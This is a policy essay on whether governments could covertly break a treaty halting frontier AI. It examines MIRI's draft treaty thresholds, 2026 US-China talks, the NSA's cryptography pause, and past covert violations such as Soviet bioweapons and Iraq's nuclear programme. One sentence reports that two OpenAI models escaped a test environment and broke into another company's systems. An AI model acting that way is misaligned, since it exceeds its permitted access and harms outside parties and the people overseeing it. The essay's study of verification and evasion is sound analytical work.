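# Could governments secretly break their own ban on advanced AI? State cheating and the verification of AI treaties

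## What a halt to frontier AI would forbid, and where talks stand

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, such as the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A halt would be an agreement among states to stop developing more capable ones. No company or ministry could lawfully train a better model, but hospitals, programmers and other users could keep the models they already have. No government has accepted a halt, and most of the pressure for one has come from outside government. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, gathered more than 50,000 signatures for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the signers wanted the ban to last until scientists broadly agree that the work can be safe and the public strongly supports it.

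A state can enforce such a rule against its own companies with ordinary tools like licences, searches and prosecutions. It is less obvious who enforces it against the state, which has the money, the secrecy, the chips and the police. The fear is of a covert state project, meaning frontier AI development that a government secretly runs or protects while bound by a halt. The two questions are whether a government is the party best placed to break its own ban, and whether other governments can tell if it has. The answers could differ, since a government might easily keep a project out of the domestic press but fail to hide the power lines from a rival's satellites. The second question probably matters more for whether a halt can last, because a government that would rather comply still has to plan for rivals it cannot check. Verification means the ways one party gains confidence that another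 is keeping the agreed rules.

### How developers make a frontier model

A model is stored as a file of hundreds of billions to trillions of numbers called weights. In training, a program feeds the model text and other data, measures how far its output is from the desired output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this for weeks or months. A later stage, post-training, trains the model to follow instructions and reason through problems. Running the finished model is called inference. Building a model takes specialised chips, a great deal of data, algorithms (the recipe for training) and people who know how to combine them.

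People usually measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations in it. One operation is one FLOP, and the totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. For example, 10^24 FLOP is a 1 followed by 24 zeros, and each step up in the exponent means ten times as much computation. An H100-equivalent is a unit for measuring hardware, equal to the computing power of one H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia.

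Inspectors have to infer a training run's total FLOP from the number of chips and how long they ran, which is why so much of the verification literature is about chips. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second in the number formats common in training, and a real run gets perhaps half of that. One chip running for 100 days contributes about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, so about 230 chips would reach 10^24 in that time, and twice as many would reach it in half the time.

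Chips are also the easiest ingredient to count. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, and a skilled researcher can work from anywhere, but AI chips are expensive physical objects with a narrow supply chain. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty points out that Nvidia designs most of them and the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them, on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Frontier training needs thousands of chips at once. A limit on training also takes effect before a dangerous model exists, whereas a limit on inference would have to reach everyone who runs one.

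### The draft agreement of November 2025

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American nonprofit whose researchers think that superintelligence built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. In November 2025 its technical governance team published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The draft is useful even to readers who don't share MIRI's estimate of the danger, because it puts numbers on much of what a verifier would have to check. It would ban training any model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Developers training with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and have to accept monitoring, while those using less than 10^22 would have no duties. Post-training would have a lower cap of 10^23 FLOP.

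Training runs in the middle band would need approval as well as monitoring. A developer would report its code, data and estimated FLOP to a new international body, the Coalition Technical Body. American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve the run, and the technical body could pause it if the findings alarmed its staff.

The hardware threshold is 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025 and are roughly what a well-funded university laboratory has. Any larger concentration of chips would have to move into a declared facility open to monitoring, a much stricter requirement than registration. This threshold is consistent with the FLOP thresholds, though it is far below the thousands of chips used in a frontier run. On the same rough assumptions, 16 H100s need about two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP and about four years to reach 10^24, so a party that hid one such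 cluster could quickly break the monitoring rule but could hardly break the cap. The danger is that a party hides many clusters and links them together.

Limits on chips alone would not hold for long, because algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10^22 FLOP, small enough to escape all monitoring, would produce what takes 10^24 today. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by an estimated factor of 7.2. The draft therefore bans restricted research, meaning research that makes AI more capable or makes cheating harder to detect, for example by allowing one model to be trained across many scattered sites. It would also ban more efficient AI chips. Narrow applications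 such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars would stay legal. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but defend this one as unavoidable. Given the threefold figure, it is hard to see how a cap could last a decade without something like it.

The United States and China would lead the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without global enforcement, they estimate that someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The two governments would form an Executive Council that acts by unanimous consent, and other states would join over time. According to MIRI, the council's powers include approving challenge inspections, which are short-notice inspections of suspect sites. Read literally, these rules let either leading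 government block an inspection of itself. The draft partly offsets this by committing both countries to check each other with their own intelligence services.

Scher and colleagues warn that the agreement might be brought down by countries that stay outside it or by members that back a covert project. They think that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist when they wrote, but that governments may build some as they come to see what is at stake. They also expect Washington and Beijing each to assume that the other is hiding chips, so they reject any scheme that relies on voluntary declarations. They concede that the agreement has drawbacks, including the loss of the American lead in AI and the exposure of sensitive information to inspectors.

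### Where to put the cap

Other proposals set the cap higher, between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP. For each cap, the table shows the hardware needed to reach it in 100 days and the years of algorithmic progress that separate it from MIRI's figure, assuming algorithmic efficiency triples each year.

| Training cap (FLOP) | H100s needed to reach it in 100 days | Years of algorithmic progress above a 10^24 cap |
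|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | about 230 | 0 |
| 10^25 | about 2,300 | about 2 |
| 10^26 | about 23,000 | about 4 |
| 10^27 | about 230,000 | about 6 |

MIRI's cap is lower than the compute used to train some models that anyone can already download. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Under the draft, both could stay in use, but nobody could train another model with that much compute. A cap of 10^25 would permit both, but would still have ruled out the roughly 30 models that, by MIRI's count, had passed that mark by 2025, starting with GPT-4. The argument for the lower cap is that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and setting the cap too high could be an irreversible mistake.

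With a low cap on training compute, the smallest violations would fit in a modest machine room, where they are hard to spot. They are also the least alarming violations, because a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP would break the rule without coming near the frontier, and a government seeking a decisive advantage would still need thousands of chips. With a cap of 10^27 FLOP, very large programmes could legally continue, with staff and hardware in place, so a cheater would start close to its goal.

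These numbers also go out of date. If the threefold rate has held, a training run of 10^24 FLOP in December 2026 achieves about what 3 × 10^24 FLOP did when the draft came out, which is not far below the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1. A more serious problem, according to Scher and colleagues, is that limits on training will no longer be enough once someone has trained a model that can do much of the work of AI research. Governments would then have to control inference too, with more invasive checks. Scher and colleagues wanted a halt in place before that point.

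### The record of 2026

Many people inside the industry think that point may be near. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". In it, the signers cite the leading companies' belief that they could be close to automating AI research (reproduced in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the statement as companies. It came shortly after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

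The signers asked for less than a halt. They said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and they wanted the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stressed that the text does not call for a stop or a pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signers, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself, with a third party able to confirm that everyone else was slowing too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies' position as one in which none can risk slowing down alone. States face the same problem, but they have no higher authority to act as referee, as a government can for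 companies.

In September, the legislators behind three state AI safety laws called on AI companies to set up a pacing framework among themselves immediately, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). Such a framework might slow the companies, but it would not bind a defence ministry.

Governments held talks on AI in 2026 but agreed to no limits on it. In July, Reuters reported that Washington and Beijing were planning an official AI dialogue, with frontier-model risks and intellectual property protection high on the agenda, according to Asia Times (2026). Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that the two sides had held a first round by 24 September, even as President Trump publicly rejected guardrails. President Xi was on a state visit to the United States that week, and at the end of it the White House announced a "Super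 Intelligence Dialogue", to meet again by November, and a channel for communication about AI incidents. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, not the narrower meaning in MIRI's draft.) Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed both from the Chinese side. Neither government explained which incidents would call for the channel or what each would have to tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

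Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, judged that these arrangements restrain neither country's AI development and have no means of enforcement or verification. She classed them as confidence-building measures, the voluntary, non-binding steps that Washington and Moscow used in the Cold War to lower the risk of accidental escalation. Her assessment seems right. MIRI's four-stage path to adopting a halt places secure channels between senior officials in the second stage, along with advance notice of large training runs and regular disclosure of hardware. The two governments have announced neither of these last two measures.

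Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told reporters they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). In the same talks, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). In the Chinese account, Xi's remarks include one sentence on AI, about guarding against security risks and keeping AI under human control (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026).

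The most specific claim came from the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. Even if both governments keep to that, it limits only how armed forces use a model, not how large a model anyone may train. In the same interview, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. That week the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad.

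As of early December 2026, the two governments have announced no training cap, no duty to declare chips and no terms of inspection. Trump and Xi are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne expected cuts in import duties and the fate of a tariff truce to be left for that meeting.

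## Why a government is well placed to break its own ban

If Washington and Beijing agreed to a halt, each would have to enforce the ban at home as well as obey it, while a company would only have to obey it. The argument that governments are the most likely to cheat starts from this difference. It combines the claim that a government could cheat more easily than anyone else with the claim that it would want to. People often conflate the two, and the older arguments are mostly about motive.

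Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave an early version of this argument in his 1993 essay "The Coming Technological Singularity". In a passage quoted in a later commentary, *Deep Dive*, he argued that even if every government feared superhuman intelligence, work on it would continue because the economic and military rewards were too great. He thought a law against the work would only ensure that somebody else finished first. Vinge was worried about competition, and he did not claim that the state that passed the law would itself break it.

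Thirty years later, Nora Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, came closer to that claim. She argued that any country could expect enormous gains from refusing to sign a pause, or from signing and "covertly continuing AI research". She also expected illegal laboratories to appear inside the pausing countries and to train their models on hardware abroad to avoid detection. The expected gains give a country a reason to cheat, but Belrose does not explain why a ministry would find cheating easier than an illegal laboratory would. The argument that it would rests on several advantages that governments have over everyone else.

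### What a government has that others lack

A rich state can hide the cost of a large training run more easily than a listed company can. At the price MIRI uses, about $31,000 for an H100, the chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days would cost about $720 million. Both a large AI company and a rich state can afford that, but a listed company has to account for the spending to auditors and shareholders. The US government spent about $100 billion on intelligence in the 2023 fiscal year and published that spending as two totals, one for national programmes and one for military ones. The chips would come to less than 1 per cent of that sum. Buildings, power and staff might double the bill, which would still be easy to hide in the total.

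A government can also make it a crime to reveal a secret project. Confidentiality agreements at a company don't stop a search warrant, and many countries protect employees who report a crime to the authorities. An intelligence officer who objects to a classified project has to complain to the same state that runs it, and may go to prison for telling a newspaper.

The US government already keeps part of its policy on frontier AI secret. In 2026 it was using an unpublished framework to decide which frontier models companies could release. After Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the records and sued for them, the government handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost everything of substance blacked out. The framework is a check on companies, so it isn't evidence of a covert state project. But if officials can hide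 the rules they use to judge companies' models, they could presumably hide a model of their own from the public at least as well.

A government can often commandeer what it doesn't own. The US Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other customers. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges companies and citizens to support intelligence work. A halt might even make chips and researchers easier for a government to obtain. MIRI's draft would gather chips into declared facilities, so the host government would know where they were and would control the territory. Many skilled researchers would also need new work.

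Domestic inspectors would answer to the government they were inspecting. If a minister appoints the head of the regulator and sets its budget, the regulator's staff are poorly placed to search that minister's laboratory and may not have the clearance to enter it. Domestic licensing can therefore do little to reassure a foreign government, even if it is strict with companies.

Governments also have far more information than companies or gangs about what foreign intelligence services can see, partly because they run satellites of their own. In late 1995 American officials showed the Indian government satellite evidence that India was preparing a nuclear test, and India put the test off. Indian engineers later did much of their work at night and returned equipment to its usual place before satellites passed over. The tests of May 1998 took the CIA by surprise. India wasn't cheating, because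 it had signed no treaty that forbade the tests, but a state bound by a halt could use the same methods.

A defence ministry would face much weaker obstacles to breaking a ban than a criminal group would. When a reader asked MIRI's governance team how a halt would stop a drug cartel from building superintelligence, a team member replied that few people have the necessary knowledge, that most of them would feel social pressure not to help, and that member states would crack down on chip smuggling. A defence ministry could buy its chips legally before the halt began, its researchers might see the work as patriotic, and the police would be on their side.

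| Advantage | Government | Large AI company | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden money | Secret budget lines | Ample funds, but auditors and investors see them | Illicit cash that is hard to spend on data centres |
| Enforced silence | Classification, backed by prison | Contracts, which courts can override | Threats |
| Legal exemption | Can write one for itself | Needs a government's help | None |
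| Chips and experts | Can commandeer both | Already has both | Must smuggle chips and recruit defectors |
| Domestic inspectors | Appoints and pays them | Must admit them | Can only evade or bribe them |
| Knowledge of foreign surveillance | Detailed | Slight | Slight |

The company has the advantage in chips and experts. On most of the other rows, it is weaker because it is subject to a government, so its government's protection would remove most of those weaknesses at once. The most capable cheat would probably be a partnership in which a company's engineers work under a ministry's secrecy.

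### Exemptions for defence

A government may not need to break a ban if the ban exempts its security services. The EU's AI Act of 2024, for example, exempts AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (Article 2(3)). The exemption holds "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so it covers a private contractor as well as an army. If someone later puts the same system to civilian use, the Act applies. The Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on providers that place a model on the EU market, and a ministry training a model for itself would have no reason to do that.

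The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed it on the first day. Article 3 lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that these activities respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence or most research on systems that are not yet available for use. A secret training run could also count as such research.

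These clauses are weaker evidence than they may appear, because they largely repeat limits that were decades old. The EU's founding treaties leave national security to the member states, and the Council of Europe's 1949 statute excludes national defence from its work. The clauses also come from texts that are not arms-control agreements. Governments do sign agreements that bind their armed forces, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives international inspectors access to military sites.

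Some arms control agreements also contain exemptions. Under the standard inspection agreement for states without nuclear weapons, a government may withdraw nuclear material from inspection while using it for a military activity that the treaty allows, such as powering a submarine. Inspectors then have to trust that the material is where the government claims. An AI halt with a similar clause for defensive research would exempt that research from inspection too, so a state project that used the clause would be both secret and legal.

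### The cryptography pause of 2026

The best recent evidence of how a government behaves when it restrains AI research comes from cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. It involves the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps to protect American ones. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration and the leading companies had been holding private talks about AI and encryption since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that works with AI companies on testing, that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. They had not broken it, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked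 them to pause.

VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that all three had paused at the NSA's request, with Anthropic's work on hold since October and Google's almost at a standstill since November. The same report, published on 6 December and carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), described rules the NSA was considering. People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography. AI companies would have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption. The NSA would see any significant finding in AI-assisted code-breaking first. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

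The companies have confirmed part of this. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. Both companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They do not mention a pause in the statement, and they warn that slowing legitimate research will not keep adversaries from making the same discoveries.

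In this case a government restricted a line of research and sought privileged access to its results. The reports do not show that the NSA pursued the work it had asked the companies to stop, and some evidence suggests otherwise. On 2 December the agency publicly urged everyone to move to newer encryption, which the weaknesses do not affect, and VandeHei reports that the warning came sooner than even the companies had expected. An agency that wanted only to exploit the weaknesses would have had good reason to keep quiet.

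Outsiders still have no way to check. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, complained that with the NSA one never knows whether "the sword or the shield" is in charge (Wheatley, 2026, *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*). The agency can use a weakness in someone else's encryption, and it would be among the first to know of one.

According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the New York Times reported that the NSA wanted any further cryptography research confined to a small team working closely with the agency. That may be sensible for dangerous mathematics, but the same arrangement for frontier AI under a halt would let a small, officially protected group continue research forbidden to everyone else. A rival government that learned of the group could hardly tell whether it was a defensive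 precaution or the start of a covert state project, since the staff, the secrecy and much of the work would be the same.

A halt might create such groups deliberately. MIRI's team discusses a supervised "shadow" project, in which international authorities would use only as many chips as they expect a cheat to have, to learn how far a covert project could get. The post expresses mixed feelings about the idea, which seems right, because the project would give the authorities useful warning but would also produce the forbidden knowledge. If one government ran it alone, the others would have good reason to object.

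The pause also delayed American work on AI, and such delays give a government a reason to make exceptions. One of the Reuters sources complained that Anthropic had lost nearly two months, when by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. Soghoian predicted, much as Vinge had, that foreign companies would do the research that American ones could not. Officials who came to agree with him would be under pressure to let a trusted team continue.

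### What GCHQ kept secret

GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, provides an older case from the same field. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages had to share a key in advance. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ showed that in principle they did not need to. In 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method based on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and in 1974 Malcolm Williamson found another way for two parties to agree on a key. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976, and three researchers at MIT published RSA, essentially Cocks's method, in 1977. GCHQ kept its own work classified throughout and acknowledged it only in 1997.

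Companies can keep such secrets too, if a government asks. In 1974 IBM researchers designing an encryption standard discovered a powerful method of attack, later known as differential cryptanalysis. After discussions with the NSA, they kept it secret. Academics published the method around 1990, and IBM's Don Coppersmith confirmed the story in 1994.

GCHQ broke no ban, so the case is evidence about secrecy, not cheating. It kept a major discovery from the public for more than two decades, but the discovery consisted of some papers and a few people's memories, with no large building for a satellite to photograph. The case is therefore closer to research on AI algorithms than to a training run, although testing an AI idea takes at least some chips.

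GCHQ's secrecy also failed to preserve its lead. Academics caught up within about four years of Cocks's discovery, because nobody had forbidden them to try. A halt that banned restricted research would make a cheat's progress more valuable and harder to match, because honest researchers would stop. After five years, a secret team that merely doubled the efficiency of its algorithms each year would need about a thirtieth of the computation others needed for the same result, and no open publication would help them catch up.

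### Where the advantage shrinks

The most obvious weakness in the argument is that governments have little of the computing power and expertise that frontier AI requires. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that companies owned about 80 per cent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it had catalogued, up from about 40 per cent in 2019. Expertise is also concentrated. MIRI estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that probably only hundreds of them are critical to frontier work. In the cryptography case, Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses with their own unreleased models, and the NSA, despite its mathematicians, had to ask them to stop. VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the top models for dangerous abilities.

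This objection is strong against a government that starts from nothing in secret, but weaker against one that shelters an existing company. According to Geo News, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a podcast after the pause that the government was right to make the decisions about code-breaking research. A government doesn't need to seize a company that already agrees with it. Even so, a few hundred people are a small group for a rival to watch, and it would attract attention if they stopped publishing, changing jobs and appearing at conferences. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin about it.

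A government's advantage in hiding a banned project depends on who is trying to catch it. The advantage is large against its own citizens but much smaller against a rival great power, where it may in some respects disappear. Much of a state's power at home, such as its control of courts and regulators, has no effect on foreign satellites or spies. Rivals would also watch a government more closely than a cartel or anyone else, because their intelligence services already devote much of their effort to defence ministries and their contractors. A small country with no satellites of its own would probably have almost no chance of detecting the project.

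The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, shows that a government can hide a large project from most of its own legislature and still fail to hide it from a foreign rival. The project employed roughly 130,000 people at its peak, yet most members of Congress knew nothing of it, and Harry Truman received his first full briefing only after he had become president. But Soviet spies were inside the project, and Stalin knew about the bomb before Truman mentioned it to him at Potsdam in July 1945.

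Large projects tend to leak, and that history is often cited as evidence that they always do. But a leak may come too late or be too vague to act on, and the Soviet Union hid much of a vast biological weapons programme for most of two decades. In the cryptography case, the secret lasted from October, when Anthropic paused, until early December, when the press first reported the NSA's request. A two-month pause that leaks at the end does little harm. Two months' warning of a secret training run would be more valuable, but only if the run had not already finished. Insiders are also more likely to leak in some countries than in others, since whistleblowers need someone safe to tell.

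Disagreement inside a government can help to keep it honest. Diplomats who negotiated a halt would want it to survive, and officials who defend American networks have different interests from those who attack foreign ones. A covert state project would need many of these people to cooperate or at least ignore it. But the same divisions allow part of a government to cheat on its own. President Nixon ordered the destruction of American stocks of biological weapons in 1969 and of toxins in 1970. In 1975 Senate investigators revealed that a CIA official had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin in a laboratory store anyway. No official could hide thousands of AI chips as easily as a few grams of toxin. But a few researchers with a modest cluster would be easier to overlook, and the head of government might sincerely assure a rival that no such team existed.

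### Ability and motive

A government that could cheat might still not want to. Its leaders would have to weigh the likely gain from a decisive advantage against the risks of getting caught and of an AI catastrophe. The powers in the table reduce the risk of getting caught and make success more likely, but they don't make a dangerous system safer. A leader who thought superintelligence had an even chance of killing everyone would have reason to keep to the ban even if no violation could ever be discovered, while fear of discovery would be the main deterrent for one who put the chance at one in a thousand.

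MIRI's answer to the objection that countries would cheat depends heavily on this point. Its governance team expects leaders who share its view of the danger to go to extreme lengths to stop anybody from building superintelligence, and to accept invasive inspections themselves. The team concedes that the political will is missing today. If leaders did come to share that view, the argument would be good, because a country's own citizens would be among the victims of its secret project, whereas a secret stock of missiles mainly threatens other people.

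Belrose thinks it unlikely that every government could be persuaded of the danger. She rejects the comparison with the ban on chemical weapons because she expects advanced AI to be far more useful in war than gas. She seems right about the governments of 2026. In November, Bessent insisted that American laboratories must keep their lead, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that the lead itself could be fatal.

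Fear of AI can also push a government towards cheating. Some leaders may believe that superintelligence is dangerous whoever builds it, and others that it is dangerous only in an enemy's hands. Both might sign a halt, and they would probably give the same reasons in public. But a leader who fears only an enemy's superintelligence has a motive to keep a small project going as insurance, particularly if he thinks his own engineers are more careful. MIRI's argument works for leaders who think superintelligence is dangerous whoever builds it. A government with little fear of AI might also sign, because it is behind and wants the country that is ahead to stop. It could gain a great deal from cheating and would see little danger in it.

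A government's motives can also change faster than its abilities. A 20-year halt would span at least three American presidencies, and perhaps five or more. The president who signed it might fear superintelligence as much as anyone at MIRI. A successor who thought the danger exaggerated would inherit the same secret budgets and agencies, and the list of where the chips are.

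## Governments that secretly broke treaties they had signed

Governments have secretly broken arms agreements before, and the cases that came to light give some idea of how long a covert state project could last and what might end it. The Soviet Union, Iraq and Germany each broke a treaty that bound them. In a much smaller case, two CIA officials disobeyed their own president, which is closer to what might happen inside a government that sincerely meant to comply.

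### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The Soviet Union was one of its three depositaries, the governments that keep the official text and register new members. Britain's draft had also banned research and provided for on-site inspection, but the text negotiated by the United States and the Soviet Union dropped both, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the Soviet programme. The whole programme became illegal when the convention entered into force in March 1975.

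The Soviet biological weapons programme had 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, plus a testing ground on an island in the Aral Sea. Some sites belonged to the defence ministry, and others to the ministries of health and agriculture or to Biopreparat, a new organisation that was civilian only in name. The Federation of American Scientists' *Biological Weapons* puts the workforce at 25,000 to 32,000 at its peak. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them, and it kept at least seven plants ready to start making thousands of tons within a year of an order.

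Biopreparat could hide behind Soviet industry, which already grew microbes on a large scale to make drugs and dietary supplements. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, calls this industry the programme's "legend", a spy's word for a cover story. A top-secret edict of 1971 ordered the military work, and another in 1974 promoted the same techniques in medicine, agriculture and industry, so a laboratory could explain its genetic engineering as civilian work. The weapons work was also classified more highly than the nuclear programme, because it was about to become illegal.

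The scientists had to attend KGB briefings, where they heard that the United States was secretly doing the same. American agencies had encouraged that belief by using a double agent until mid-1971 to tell Moscow falsely that the American programme had continued after President Nixon ended it in 1969. Leitenberg concluded from interviews with Soviet officials and scientists that the story did not influence the decision to cheat. But FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of the history he wrote with Zilinskas, says the story may have reinforced what Moscow already believed.

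Western governments had grounds for suspicion from 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and without inspection rights nobody could prove otherwise. The breakthrough came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, director of one of the main research institutes, defected to Britain. Between May 1990 and July 1991 American and British leaders and diplomats pressed Moscow as many as 15 times to close the programme. Politburo documents show that Mikhail Gorbachev knew about it, but he repeatedly denied it. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it in 1992 under American pressure.

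Yeltsin seems to have thought he could abolish the biological weapons programme by decree. According to Leitenberg, the officers who had run it kept their posts, and Russian negotiators dragged out talks on access to the military laboratories until the talks ended in 1996. Foreign aid programmes opened the Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites, where visitors could confirm that the work had become civilian, but three defence ministry laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote.

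### Iraq's nuclear programme

Iraq promised not to acquire nuclear weapons when it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. Unlike the Soviet biologists, its nuclear scientists worked under inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that checks nuclear material, sent inspectors twice a year to the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad. Thorne (1992) reported in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that they checked little more than a quarter of the site. Iraq did much of its secret development work at the same centre.

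Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme, code-named Petrochemical-3, cost more than $3 billion, according to Dillon and Baute's *An Overview of the IAEA Action Team Activities in Iraq*. Its main task was to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the kind that can explode. Iraqi engineers chose a method based on huge electromagnets, which the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned. Two plants, at Tarmiya and Sharqat, would together have made about 20 kilograms of bomb-grade uranium a year, enough for one weapon. The work began in the early 1980s, after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor, and stayed hidden for about nine years. The press speculated about it, but the IAEA had no hard information.

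Iraq's secret nuclear work was exposed because Iraq lost a war over something else, its invasion of Kuwait. After the defeat in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its nuclear work and admit inspectors to suspect sites. Iraq first said it had nothing to declare. At Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, the first inspection team noticed a power supply far too large for that purpose. Veterans of the Manhattan Project then studied the team's photographs of the buildings, while reconnaissance pictures showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha.

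The discs were the magnets. Inspectors arrived unannounced at a military camp to look for them, but guards kept the team at the gate. Two inspectors climbed a water tower, saw a convoy leaving by the back, and sent colleagues after it by car. Those colleagues photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with the equipment. On 7 July Iraq admitted to enriching uranium and declared nearly 400 tonnes of uranium that it had never reported.

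Iraq still denied trying to build a bomb. In September inspectors found documents in Baghdad that proved otherwise, and were held in a parking lot for three days and nights because they refused to give the documents back. Much remained hidden until August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, the minister who had run the programme, left the country and his government hurriedly released more papers. These showed that, after invading Kuwait, Iraq had started a crash project to make a first bomb from its research reactor fuel, which the IAEA had been checking. Inspectors needed more than four years to uncover the full programme, even with access that no state would accept voluntarily.

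### Germany under the Versailles treaty

Germany signed the Versailles treaty in 1919 without taking part in the negotiations. The treaty limited its army to 100,000 men and banned it from having tanks, submarines, chemical weapons or an air force. Allied inspectors could go anywhere in the country at any time, and carried out 33,381 inspections, according to Fred Tanner's chapter in *From Versailles to Baghdad*, a study from the UN's disarmament research institute. Much of the disarmament was real. By the spring of 1922 Germany had reportedly destroyed almost six million rifles and more than 13,000 aeroplanes. A general inspection that began in 1924 found that Germany had complied with 95 per cent of the terms.

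*Long-Term Deception* (Gordon, 2018) describes how a liaison office in the German defence ministry obstructed Allied inspectors, and how staff at the sites were often warned before the inspectors arrived. The more important work took place in Russia, where the inspectors had no rights. Under secret agreements made in 1922, the German army set up a flying school and aircraft test centre at Lipetsk. Officers left the army on paper before going there, and aircraft flew out disguised as mail planes. A commercial flying school gave the pilots their first training, and the new state airline, Lufthansa, employed some of them.

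Officials paid for this by inflating the defence budget's estimates for items such as parts and labour, then diverting the surplus. The French marshal Ferdinand Foch had wanted the treaty to control German military spending, but the negotiators left that out. The University of Notre Dame's *Historian offers first deep dive into secret German-Soviet alliance* mentions hundreds of German soldiers, engineers and scientists in the Soviet Union, far fewer people than worked for Biopreparat.

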